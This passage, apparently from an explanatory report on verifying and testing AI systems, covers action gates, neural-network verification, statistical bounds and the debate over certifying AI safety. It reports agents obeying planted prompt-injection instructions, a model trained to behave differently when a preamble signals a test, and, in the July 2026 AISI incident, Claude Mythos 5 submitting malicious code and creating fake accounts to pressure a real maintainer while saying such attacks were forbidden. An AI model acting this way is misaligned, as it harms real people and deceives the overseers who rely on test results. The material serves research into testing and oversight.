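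The certificate may also be worthless in practice. With only 18 examples, even a threshold set at the lowest score does not guarantee a 5% limit, because the next violation has a 1 in 19 chance of scoring lower. The gate can then meet the limit only by blocking everything. Ray tested 23 classifiers on 132 short task descriptions, of which 35 were harmful, and reserved half of the examples for testing. Every classifier's threshold for a 5% limit blocked all actions. With a 10% limit, the gate based on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful tasks but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. Such a gate satisfies its certificate much as the silent program satisfies every refutable property that any program has.

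A block may also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate classifiers. After a block, one finishes safely and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without a gate can't show which type of system an agent is, so we have to run the agent with the gate in place to find out how much the gate will reduce its performance.

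Ray did this with a small language model as the agent, in 949 test runs per setting. The tests included harmful instructions planted in the data the agent read. Without a gate, the agent carried out the planted instruction in 45 runs, or 4.7%. A gate whose classifier had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) reduced this to 4 runs, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter classifier blocked only 12% of calls, and the agent completed 24.3% of its tasks. But the agent still carried out the planted instruction in 30 runs, and the drop from 45 may be due to chance.

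Ray also compared reruns of the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. With the smaller classifier, 34 tasks went wrong only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger classifier, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the tasks that went wrong only with a gate as proof that blocking an action can lead the agent into a violation it would otherwise have avoided. Some of them may reflect variation between runs, especially with the larger classifier, where the two numbers are close.

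## Counterexamples in trained models, 2017–2026

A trained neural network computes every output in a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so the halting argument behind the Rice–Shapiro theorem doesn't apply to it. Each of its *units* multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds the results, and usually applies a simple function such as *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The weights are set during training.

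It is still easier to confirm a fault in a trained model than to confirm that the model is correct. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "stop sign", and we want the label to stay the same when we change each colour value by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One altered picture with a different label is a violation, and we can confirm it by running the network once. To show that there is no violation, we have to account for every altered picture. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with five options for each there are 5^3072 altered pictures, a number with 2,148 digits.

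### Working through the cases

For networks of ReLU units, one method can always determine whether a forbidden output is possible. For any given input, a ReLU unit is either off, with output 0, or on, passing its sum along unchanged. Once we fix which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and we can use *linear programming*, a standard optimisation method, to check whether a forbidden output can occur. A network with k units has at most 2^k such cases, so the search ends. But the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions, have 300 units each, and 2^300 is far too many cases to try.

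Programs called *verifiers* avoid most of the cases by computing bounds. Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1, feeds x to one ReLU unit and −x to another, and adds their outputs. We want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2, but this bound is too loose. If we split the range at 0, only one unit can be on in each half, so the total is at most 1, which completes the proof. Each further split can double the number of cases, and a difficult network may need a great many.

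The finished list of cases is a certificate, because another program can recheck every one, but the list can be exponentially long.

### NP and coNP

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question is in *NP* if every "yes" has a short certificate that a machine can check in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is in *coNP* if every "no" has one. The question "Does this network have a violation in this region?" is in NP because a violating input is a certificate for "yes". The same input is a certificate for "no" when the question is "Is this network free of violations in this region?", so that question is in coNP. The two classes resemble the confirmable and refutable properties, except that the evidence must be short and quick to check, not just finite.

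In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier they tested on the ACAS Xu networks. They also proved that deciding whether a violation exists is *NP-complete*, meaning it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

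We can build such a network with one layer of ReLU units. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause gets one unit, which for "A or not B or C" computes ReLU(b − a − c). When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the result is 1 if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only values that make the clause false, and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables, with two units for each variable. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. An input is a violation if the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. The network then has a violation exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula.

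If every violation-free network had a short certificate, then every unsatisfiable formula would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P, the class of questions that an efficient algorithm can answer, differs from NP. This limit therefore depends on an unproved conjecture, unlike the Rice–Shapiro theorem, which rules out a general method outright. It also does not rule out a short proof about one particular network.

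### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from 8 teams a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the properties, refuted 1,182 and left 209 unresolved.

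| Networks | Weights | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT, image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
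| All 24 groups in the main track | from about 100 to 138 million | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

(One of the 209 is an answer that the organisers marked as wrong. On the others the winner gave no answer in time.)

The tools have improved greatly on the older problems. The ACAS Xu questions originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Three of the tools now settle each of the 186 questions within 116 seconds.

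The table also shows that a network's size is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved every property of the largest network and left 77 questions about much smaller ones unanswered. The number of units that can switch on or off within the region matters more. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its units can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove. As with static analysis, the proof depends on how the function is written.

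Finding a violation is generally easier than proving that none exists. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple. It changes an input step by step towards a violation, and if that fails, it computes bounds without splitting any cases. It found 1,007 violations and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs. The competition also included 100 networks made from 3-SAT formulas by a construction like the one above. The verifier NNV found a violation in all 50 of these networks that had one, and proved none of the other 50 safe.

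The easy search can miss violations, though. One group of 60 questions includes violations deliberately hidden from the nudging method. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the group, found 45. More generally, if secure cryptography is possible, a network can contain a violation that no efficient test will find.

The scoring rules reflect the asymmetry too. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run through the network, while a reported proof needs no evidence and counts as correct unless someone finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported that all 200 ViT properties hold, and the next best tool proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, although the organisers recorded ten wrong or unsupported answers from it on other questions. SobolBox samples inputs and looks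 for extreme outputs. It received credit for 204 "proved" answers, even though its developer describes such answers as unsound.

Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, accepting a "proved" answer means trusting the verifier's code. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the second-place verifier over two months at the direction of Vibecheck's developers.

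Counterexamples need some care because computers round numbers, while most proofs concern exact arithmetic. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 an input had to lie exactly inside the region. If the output missed the forbidden range by up to 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof.

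### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Some questions about language models, such as whether a chatbot will ever give dangerous medical advice, are hard to put into a verifier's terms because nobody can write "dangerous" as a condition on a few output numbers. A model also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Testers therefore run the model many times and count failures.

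Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. We can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.1%. If people then use the model 10 million times, the result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures. Lowering that number to 10 would take 3 million clean runs. The 95% describes the method, since fewer than one tester in 20 would get 3,000 clean runs if the true failure rate were above 0.1%.

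One failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the model's failure rate only from 0.1% to about 0.16%, but it proves that the model can fail.

The calculation assumes that the test runs are random draws from actual use. If a tester runs 30 prompts 100 times each, and a prompt that goes wrong tends to go wrong every time, the 3,000 runs carry little more information than 30 runs, and the bound is closer to 10%. The test may also miss some types of use. If 1% of uses are of an untested type in which the model fails half the time, it will fail 50,000 times in 10 million uses, whatever the bound was. Deliberate misuse makes this problem harder, because an attacker looks for whatever the testers left out. In the terms of Bougé's theory of testing, "use resembles the test" is a hypothesis of the battery, and the test runs don't establish it.

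### A model that adapts to the test

A model's own behaviour can make the hypothesis false. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what follows if a model behaves differently when something in its input indicates a test. The definitions are:

- A *history* is a finite exchange of inputs and responses.
- An *evaluation regime* is a test procedure, which can produce only a finite set of histories.
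- A *hypothesis* specifies how the model behaves on every possible history.
- A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal that is correlated with testing. The signal may be a stock phrase in the instructions, and the model need not have any concept of a test.
- A hypothesis is *verifiable* under a regime if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for everything the testers could record.

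The theorem assumes that the testers observe behaviour on only finitely many histories, that the possible models include some whose behaviour depends on the signal, and that two of the hypotheses agree on every tested history but differ on others. Under these assumptions, no test in the regime can distinguish those two hypotheses. One may describe a model that always behaves well, and the other a model that behaves well only when the signal is present.

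The probability of a transcript is the product of one factor for each input the testers choose and one for each of the model's responses. These factors are the same under both hypotheses on the tested histories, so every transcript, and every verdict based on transcripts, is equally likely under both.

The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It describes two total programs that agree on a finite sample and differ elsewhere, which would cause the same trouble even if no model were evaluation-aware. With awareness, more testing of the same kind doesn't help, because the signal is present in every test. The theorem also doesn't estimate how likely a given model is to be of the adapting type, and it doesn't limit refutation.

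Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that suggests making tests harder to distinguish from use as a remedy. If the signal carries I nats of information about whether the model is being tested or used, the probability of any behaviour can differ between the two by at most √(2I). About 0.69 nats is enough to tell them apart every time. With I = 0.005, the bound guarantees only that a failure rate will be at most 10 percentage points higher in use than in testing. To limit the rise to 0.1 points, testers would have to reduce I to 0.0000005, so their tests would have to imitate actual use almost perfectly.

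In one simulation, agents had to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping into lava. One agent avoided the lava regardless of the layout. Another took the safe path when there were plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. In the test layouts, the bridge always had guardrails, and over 100,000 episodes the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. The original test had enough episodes to measure a small failure rate, but it included no layouts without guardrails.

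Santos-Grueiro showed that a real language model can be of this type by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to output the label "refuse" after a preamble that announced an evaluation and "comply" after one that announced deployment. On prompts it had not seen in training, it gave the right label every time. Because the model was deliberately trained to switch between two harmless labels, the experiment shows that such a model is possible but gives no evidence that ordinary training produces one.

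The switch also depended on exact wording. In 2,880 trials with reworded preambles, the model output the right label only 15.9% of the time. Two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label, and all but one of the rest were "refuse", even when the preamble described deployment. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that test results are fragile. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd, but would have found the hidden "comply" behaviour only once in 2,880 trials.

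### The July incident, replayed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet, and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

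In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested an innocent explanation, that it may have attacked only because it thought they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they gave it the same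 summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed, but its actions did not change. It attacked in every sample even with all 16 insertions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. At that rate, a tester who ran only five samples would have a 53% chance of seeing no attack.

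Mythos 5 would therefore have passed a test made only of questions, although it failed a test of its actions. Six of the seven models in the comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question's wording, and three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

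The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be undergoing an alignment test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Here the signal in Santos-Grueiro's theorem appears without anyone having planted it. It weakens only the good results, because if a model behaves well while its reasoning mentions a test, we don't know what it would do otherwise.

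Bad behaviour under the same conditions is harder to excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated, often on poor grounds. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, which many human programmers use. The replay starts from a single run, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would happen elsewhere. It also puts the prohibition in the model's own summary, whereas in practice a prohibition would normally come from the user or developer.

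### What failure shows about ability

Testers also want to know what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a company's network. "The model can do this task" means that it succeeds with some prompt, some set of tools and some number of attempts. Like Popper's "there are white ravens", this claim reverses the asymmetry. One success confirms it, provided that the testers can recognise a success and that luck is an unlikely explanation. A right answer to a single yes-or-no question shows almost nothing, because it could easily be a guess.

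Failed attempts are weaker evidence, because they cover only the arrangements the testers tried. The zero-failure bound applies here too, with "success" in place of "failure", so after 50 unsuccessful attempts the success rate could still be nearly 6%. If it is 1%, the testers have a 61% chance of getting 50 failures in a row, while someone who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures cover only one prompt and one set of tools. Tests can therefore refute but not confirm the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, and the same is true of the claim that it never misbehaves.

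Testers can remove known obstacles. AISI switches off the filters that block dangerous requests, because a model that refuses a task, or is stopped by a filter, may still be able to do it. The July incident resulted partly from this policy. Removing obstacles doesn't address *sandbagging*, where a model does badly on purpose when its input suggests a test.

In June 2025, a counterexample overturned a negative result about reasoning models. Researchers at Apple had reported that the leading models of the time failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle once the number of disks became large. They had required the models to write out every move, and solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. Alex Lawsen replied that several models solved the 15-disk puzzle when he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves. His trials were preliminary,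 but one working program is enough to show that a model can solve the puzzle. The original failures still show that the models could not reliably write out thousands of moves under those conditions, though many readers drew a broader conclusion from them.

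## Can AI be certified safe? The dispute of 2021–2026

A test can show that an AI system does harm but not that it never will, so anyone who wants certainty needs a proof. The researchers in this dispute all accept the theorems of Turing, Gödel and Rice but disagree about what they imply for such proofs. Some hold that the theorems rule them out for any advanced system. Others would build only systems simple enough that the theorems don't apply, or would refuse to run any system that lacks a proof.

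### The case against certification

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that a proof convinces us only if we trust whoever or whatever checked it. If a program did the checking, someone should check that program, and then the tool they used to check it. The chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that further checking can raise our confidence in a proof, a program or an AI system but never bring it to 100%. His argument is hard to dispute, but it applies equally to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, so it doesn't show that AI poses a special difficulty.

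Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, gave an argument that doesn't depend on fallible checkers. They suppose that an algorithm Harm(R, D) can always tell whether program R will harm people when it runs on data D. For any program T and input I, they then write another program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so this program does harm exactly when T stops on I. The algorithm Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To apply this to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can include any program and data, and that at least one of its operations harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise.

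The most sweeping version comes from Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. AGI here means a system that can carry out any computation and can rewrite its own code without restriction. He makes three claims:

- No algorithm can certify such a system without errors, without missing safe systems and in a reasonable time.
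- Even if a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell in general whether it will be safe after it next rewrites itself.
- A second AI can't supervise the first, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI is itself a general AI and needs a supervisor too.

He infers that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

### Every program and this program

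*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that Rice's theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about a particular one. It points out that we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves explain their result as meaning that no single algorithm works in every case. Likewise, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeepers for AI agents, is about certifying all safe programs, not a particular one.

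The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues is stronger than this objection suggests, because it concerns one fixed program, R, whose input varies. If R runs whatever program it finds in its input D, no algorithm can tell for every D whether R will do harm.

But then we already know that R is unsafe, because a single input proves it. That input is a program that calls the harmful operation, which R would run. A certifier should therefore reject R. The full set of inputs to keep away from R remains undecidable.

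The assumption also conflates simulating a program with obeying it. Someone with pencil and paper can work through any program, including one whose last line is "harm humans", without hurting anybody. CSER similarly argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines.

A monitor can contain even HaltHarm if the labelled instruction is the only way to do harm. It lets T run without a time limit and blocks the instruction if the program reaches it. This prevents every harm and never interferes with a harmless run, even though nobody can predict in every case whether the program will reach the instruction. With real systems the hard part is recognising a harmful action, a problem that the proof avoids by giving harm its own instruction.

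Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the system and rejected the idea. Formal verification works for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that such limits are unacceptable for a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which systems will be useful, and it doesn't follow from computability theory.

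CSER is too relaxed about ordinary code. Its researchers write that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The Goldbach program took no special effort to write, and nobody yet knows whether it will stop. Its outcome may be predictable in principle, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether to approve it.

### Systems that always stop

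Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can sort arbitrary AI systems into aligned and misaligned ones. But developers choose which systems to build. They can start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which gives them infinitely many systems that need no further check. Melo and colleagues assume that a *judge function* can decide, for any input and output, whether the output is acceptable. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop.

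A neural network meets this condition because it computes each output in a fixed number of steps. If its input always has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle we can run the network on all of them and apply the judge function to each output.

Melo and colleagues go too far when they write that a guarantee of halting makes other properties decidable too. If inputs can have any length, no algorithm can decide even whether a program that always halts ever outputs an odd number. The fixed input length makes alignment decidable, because a finite table then covers everything the system can do.

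A step limit has the same effect if it is the same for all inputs, because it also limits how much input the system can read. If the limit grows with the length of the input, the question remains undecidable in general. This matters for AI agents, which call a language model repeatedly until the task is done. Melo and colleagues point out that such a loop can destroy the guarantee and suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop. The counter must have a fixed limit, and every web page or message the agent reads counts as input.

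A property decidable in this sense can still be infeasible to check. Melo and colleagues mention 2^80 cases as a number that might be tractable. Checking that many at 10^18 cases per second would take two weeks and would cover all inputs of 80 bits, or ten characters of text at 8 bits each. For 100 characters, the number of cases has 241 digits.

They therefore prefer a filter. The system computes its answer, the judge function examines it, and if it is unacceptable the user gets a harmless standard reply instead. The filtered system never gives an unacceptable answer, whatever the network inside it does. This holds even if the system runs forever, because then it gives no answer. Halting is needed only to ensure that the user gets a reply. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge function, and that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned.

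Gumbau Mezquita replied to them with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns *finite structures*, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. The complete record of a computation that stops is an example, with its steps and memory cells as the objects. For any program, we can write a logical sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program stops. The negation of that sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure could confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. No algorithm can do that, so no such list can be produced.

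He concedes that we can certify one fixed finite system by exhaustive search. But he argues that an AI that rewrites itself may end up on any finite hardware, so its certificate would have to cover all such hardware.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because it rules out a single method that works for all sentences, not proofs of individual ones. Lamport's argument that a producer never puts a message into a full buffer takes a few lines and holds for buffers of every size. Someone who wants to run a system on one particular machine also doesn't need a claim about all machines. If the system later moves to a larger machine, its owner needs either a new proof for that machine or a general proof that covers both.

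The amount of computation the search requires does matter for a single machine. Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which is decidable because it is finite, but has about 10^44 positions. His formal result is that checking can be intractable in the worst case over all possible specifications, though he notes that this doesn't make every specification intractable.

### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

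Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* that computers run only programs with a proof that they meet a specification, so nobody has to recognise every safe program. The idea of attaching such a proof to software, called *proof-carrying code*, comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. AI systems would discover the algorithms and write both the code and the proof. People would write the specification with AI assistance, and the proof checker would not involve the AI. Tamper-resistant hardware would enforce the rule, so that a DNA synthesis machine, for example, wouldn't start without a proof that the order is safe.

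The arrangement works because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python program that checks proofs written in the Metamath language in time proportional to their length.

A proof checker avoids most of the regress of supervisors. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises can examine only a bounded part of the system's behaviour, so something can always go wrong outside that part. This is true of testers, but his formal definition of a bounded verifier covers only verifiers that judge a system by its behaviour on finitely many inputs, which a proof checker doesn't do. The static analysis that proves 2 × x is always even covers infinitely many inputs without running the program on any. A checker also doesn't need to rewrite itself, so nobody has to worry about what it will become. Yampolskiy's doubt remains,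 but it now concerns the checker's 300 lines of code and the computer that runs them.

No sound proof system can prove every safe program safe, so a designer who accepts only programs with a safety proof will reject some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as a sacrifice that proof-carrying code forces on an AI. The size of the sacrifice depends on the safety property being proved.

If a rule can be checked output by output, as "never outputs 0" can, requiring a proof of safety excludes no safe behaviour. Any safe program can be wrapped in a filter that leaves its function unchanged and makes the proof trivial. The designer rejects only particular program texts, and the filter adds running time.

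If we accept only programs that a given sound proof system can prove stop on every input, we lose some functions entirely, however we program them. Suppose we list all the accepted programs. The program that, on input n, runs the nth program on the list on input n and adds 1 always stops, but it computes a different function from every program on the list. This example is artificial, and nobody has shown that a useful AI system would have to compute such a function.

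Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how.

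For a fixed machine with finitely many states and inputs, the conclusion is correct, and we don't need Gödel to reach it. We could list every state the machine can reach, and if none of them breaks the rule, the list is a proof. But this proof may be far too long to write down. In practice, we know only that nobody has found a proof yet, and a safe system may not have a short one. If NP and coNP differ, some violation-free neural networks have no short proof of safety. An unproved system may therefore have no violation for an attacker to find.

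Their forecast about proof search has held up well. In 2023 they wrote that automated theorem proving seemed to be on the verge of a revolution, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used an AI model to generate the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tegmark and Omohundro also think that neural networks are too messy to verify, so they want to convert what a network has learned into ordinary programs, which is a separate problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, illustrates the limits of this approach with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how they recognise their own mother.

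### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that if the rule sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rewriting will change its safety status. One condition is that the silent program counts as unsafe. This excludes every safety rule of the form "never does X", but a small change to the proof extends the result to such rules.

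The theorem is sound, but he draws two unsound conclusions from it. One is that no algorithm can tell whether the successor of a program already known to be safe will also be safe. His own example contradicts this. In it, "safe" means stopping on every input, and the successor runs forever on every input except possibly 0. The successor is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right.

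The other claim, that lasting certification is possible only for systems that stop changing, has a counterexample. Suppose "safe" means that a program stops on every input and never outputs 0, and suppose the rewriting rule adds 1 to every output, except that 5 becomes 0. This rule meets all his conditions, because the program that always outputs 5 is safe and its successor isn't. But if a system starts by always outputting 6, the rule makes it always output 7, then 8, and so on. It never stops changing, and we can prove in one line that it will always be safe.

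More generally, a system that rewrites itself can be required to prove that each new version is safe. A version may hand over to a successor only after a fixed checker has accepted a proof of the successor's safety. Since the original version is safe and every handover leads to a safe version, every version that ever runs is safe. The certificates therefore combine into a single proof, in the same way that Lamport's invariants cover runs of any length, although Gumbau Mezquita objects to this arrangement that a chain of certificates "never composes into a single certificate of persistence". No algorithm is needed to decide which rewritings preserve safety, because the checker rejects every successor that comes without a proof.

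As he says, this makes the system wait while the checker works and give up improvements that it can't prove safe. The checker must also be out of the system's reach, or the first rewrite might remove it.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a harder problem that arises if the system relies on its own reasoning instead of an outside checker. Suppose the system reasons in a theory T and wants to approve a successor that will take any action that T proves safe. It would have to prove, in T, that whatever T proves safe really is safe. But by Martin Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only when it already proves A. The system could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. An outside checker avoids the problem because the people who installed it have already decided to trust T.

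The two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. Yampolskiy himself wrote that, ideally, every generation of a self-improving system should produce a proof of its safety that outsiders can verify.

### Proofs about the world

The claim "never injures anyone", unlike "never outputs 0", depends on people, roads and weather as well as the program, so no proof about code alone can establish it. Yampolskiy quotes a warning by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues that it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a proof would have to include.

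Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, built their approach around this difficulty. (Seshia is one of the authors, as are Tegmark and Omohundro.) Their safety guarantee has three components:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

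The evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. "Safety" here has a broad sense, not the strict one of Alpern and Schneider.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 30 metres above the ground. The world model might assume that the altimeter is never wrong by more than 2 metres and that no gust pushes the drone down by more than 5 metres. It is then enough to prove that the program always climbs when the altimeter shows less than 40 metres, and that the drone sinks by at most 3 metres before the climb takes effect. The proof covers every flight that fits the assumptions and no others. As in Bougé's theory of testing, the conclusion depends partly on the hypotheses.

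The designers can make the assumptions pessimistic, for instance by allowing for gusts stronger than any on record, but if they overdo it, no useful drone will pass. They can also attach a probability to the model. If the chance of harm is one in a million under the model, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in some way that matters, the chance of harm in the real world is only guaranteed to be at most about 1.0001%. Beyond a certain point, only a better model can improve the guarantee.

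The claim that the world always behaves as the model allows is universal, like "all swans are white", so observations can refute it but not confirm it. Refuting it is still useful, because a monitor can compare sensor readings with the model and switch to a safe mode when they disagree, provided the disagreement shows up before an accident.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as evidence that such guarantees are worth having. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, even though engineers were still uncertain about wind, steel and traffic.

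For AI the models are much less mature. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose error we can measure, so that a proof can account for it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that a system with accurate predictions can still make unsafe decisions because of errors elsewhere, such as in its memory or planning.

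Specifications are a weak point too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies of formal verification for agents based on language models. Tools that translate requirements from ordinary language into logic usually produce well-formed formulas, but these often have the wrong meaning. A proof that an agent satisfies a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance.

The largest practical attempt at guaranteed safe AI is the Safeguarded AI programme, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. It was meant to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a phase in which a dedicated team would have developed the machine learning for the programme,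 because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities soon.

In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools that let AI agents write specifications and proofs on a large scale. Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to review. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, which Tegmark and Omohundro singled out in 2023 as a field where it is fairly easy to write down what we want, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

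## Clearing programs written by AI agents, November 2026

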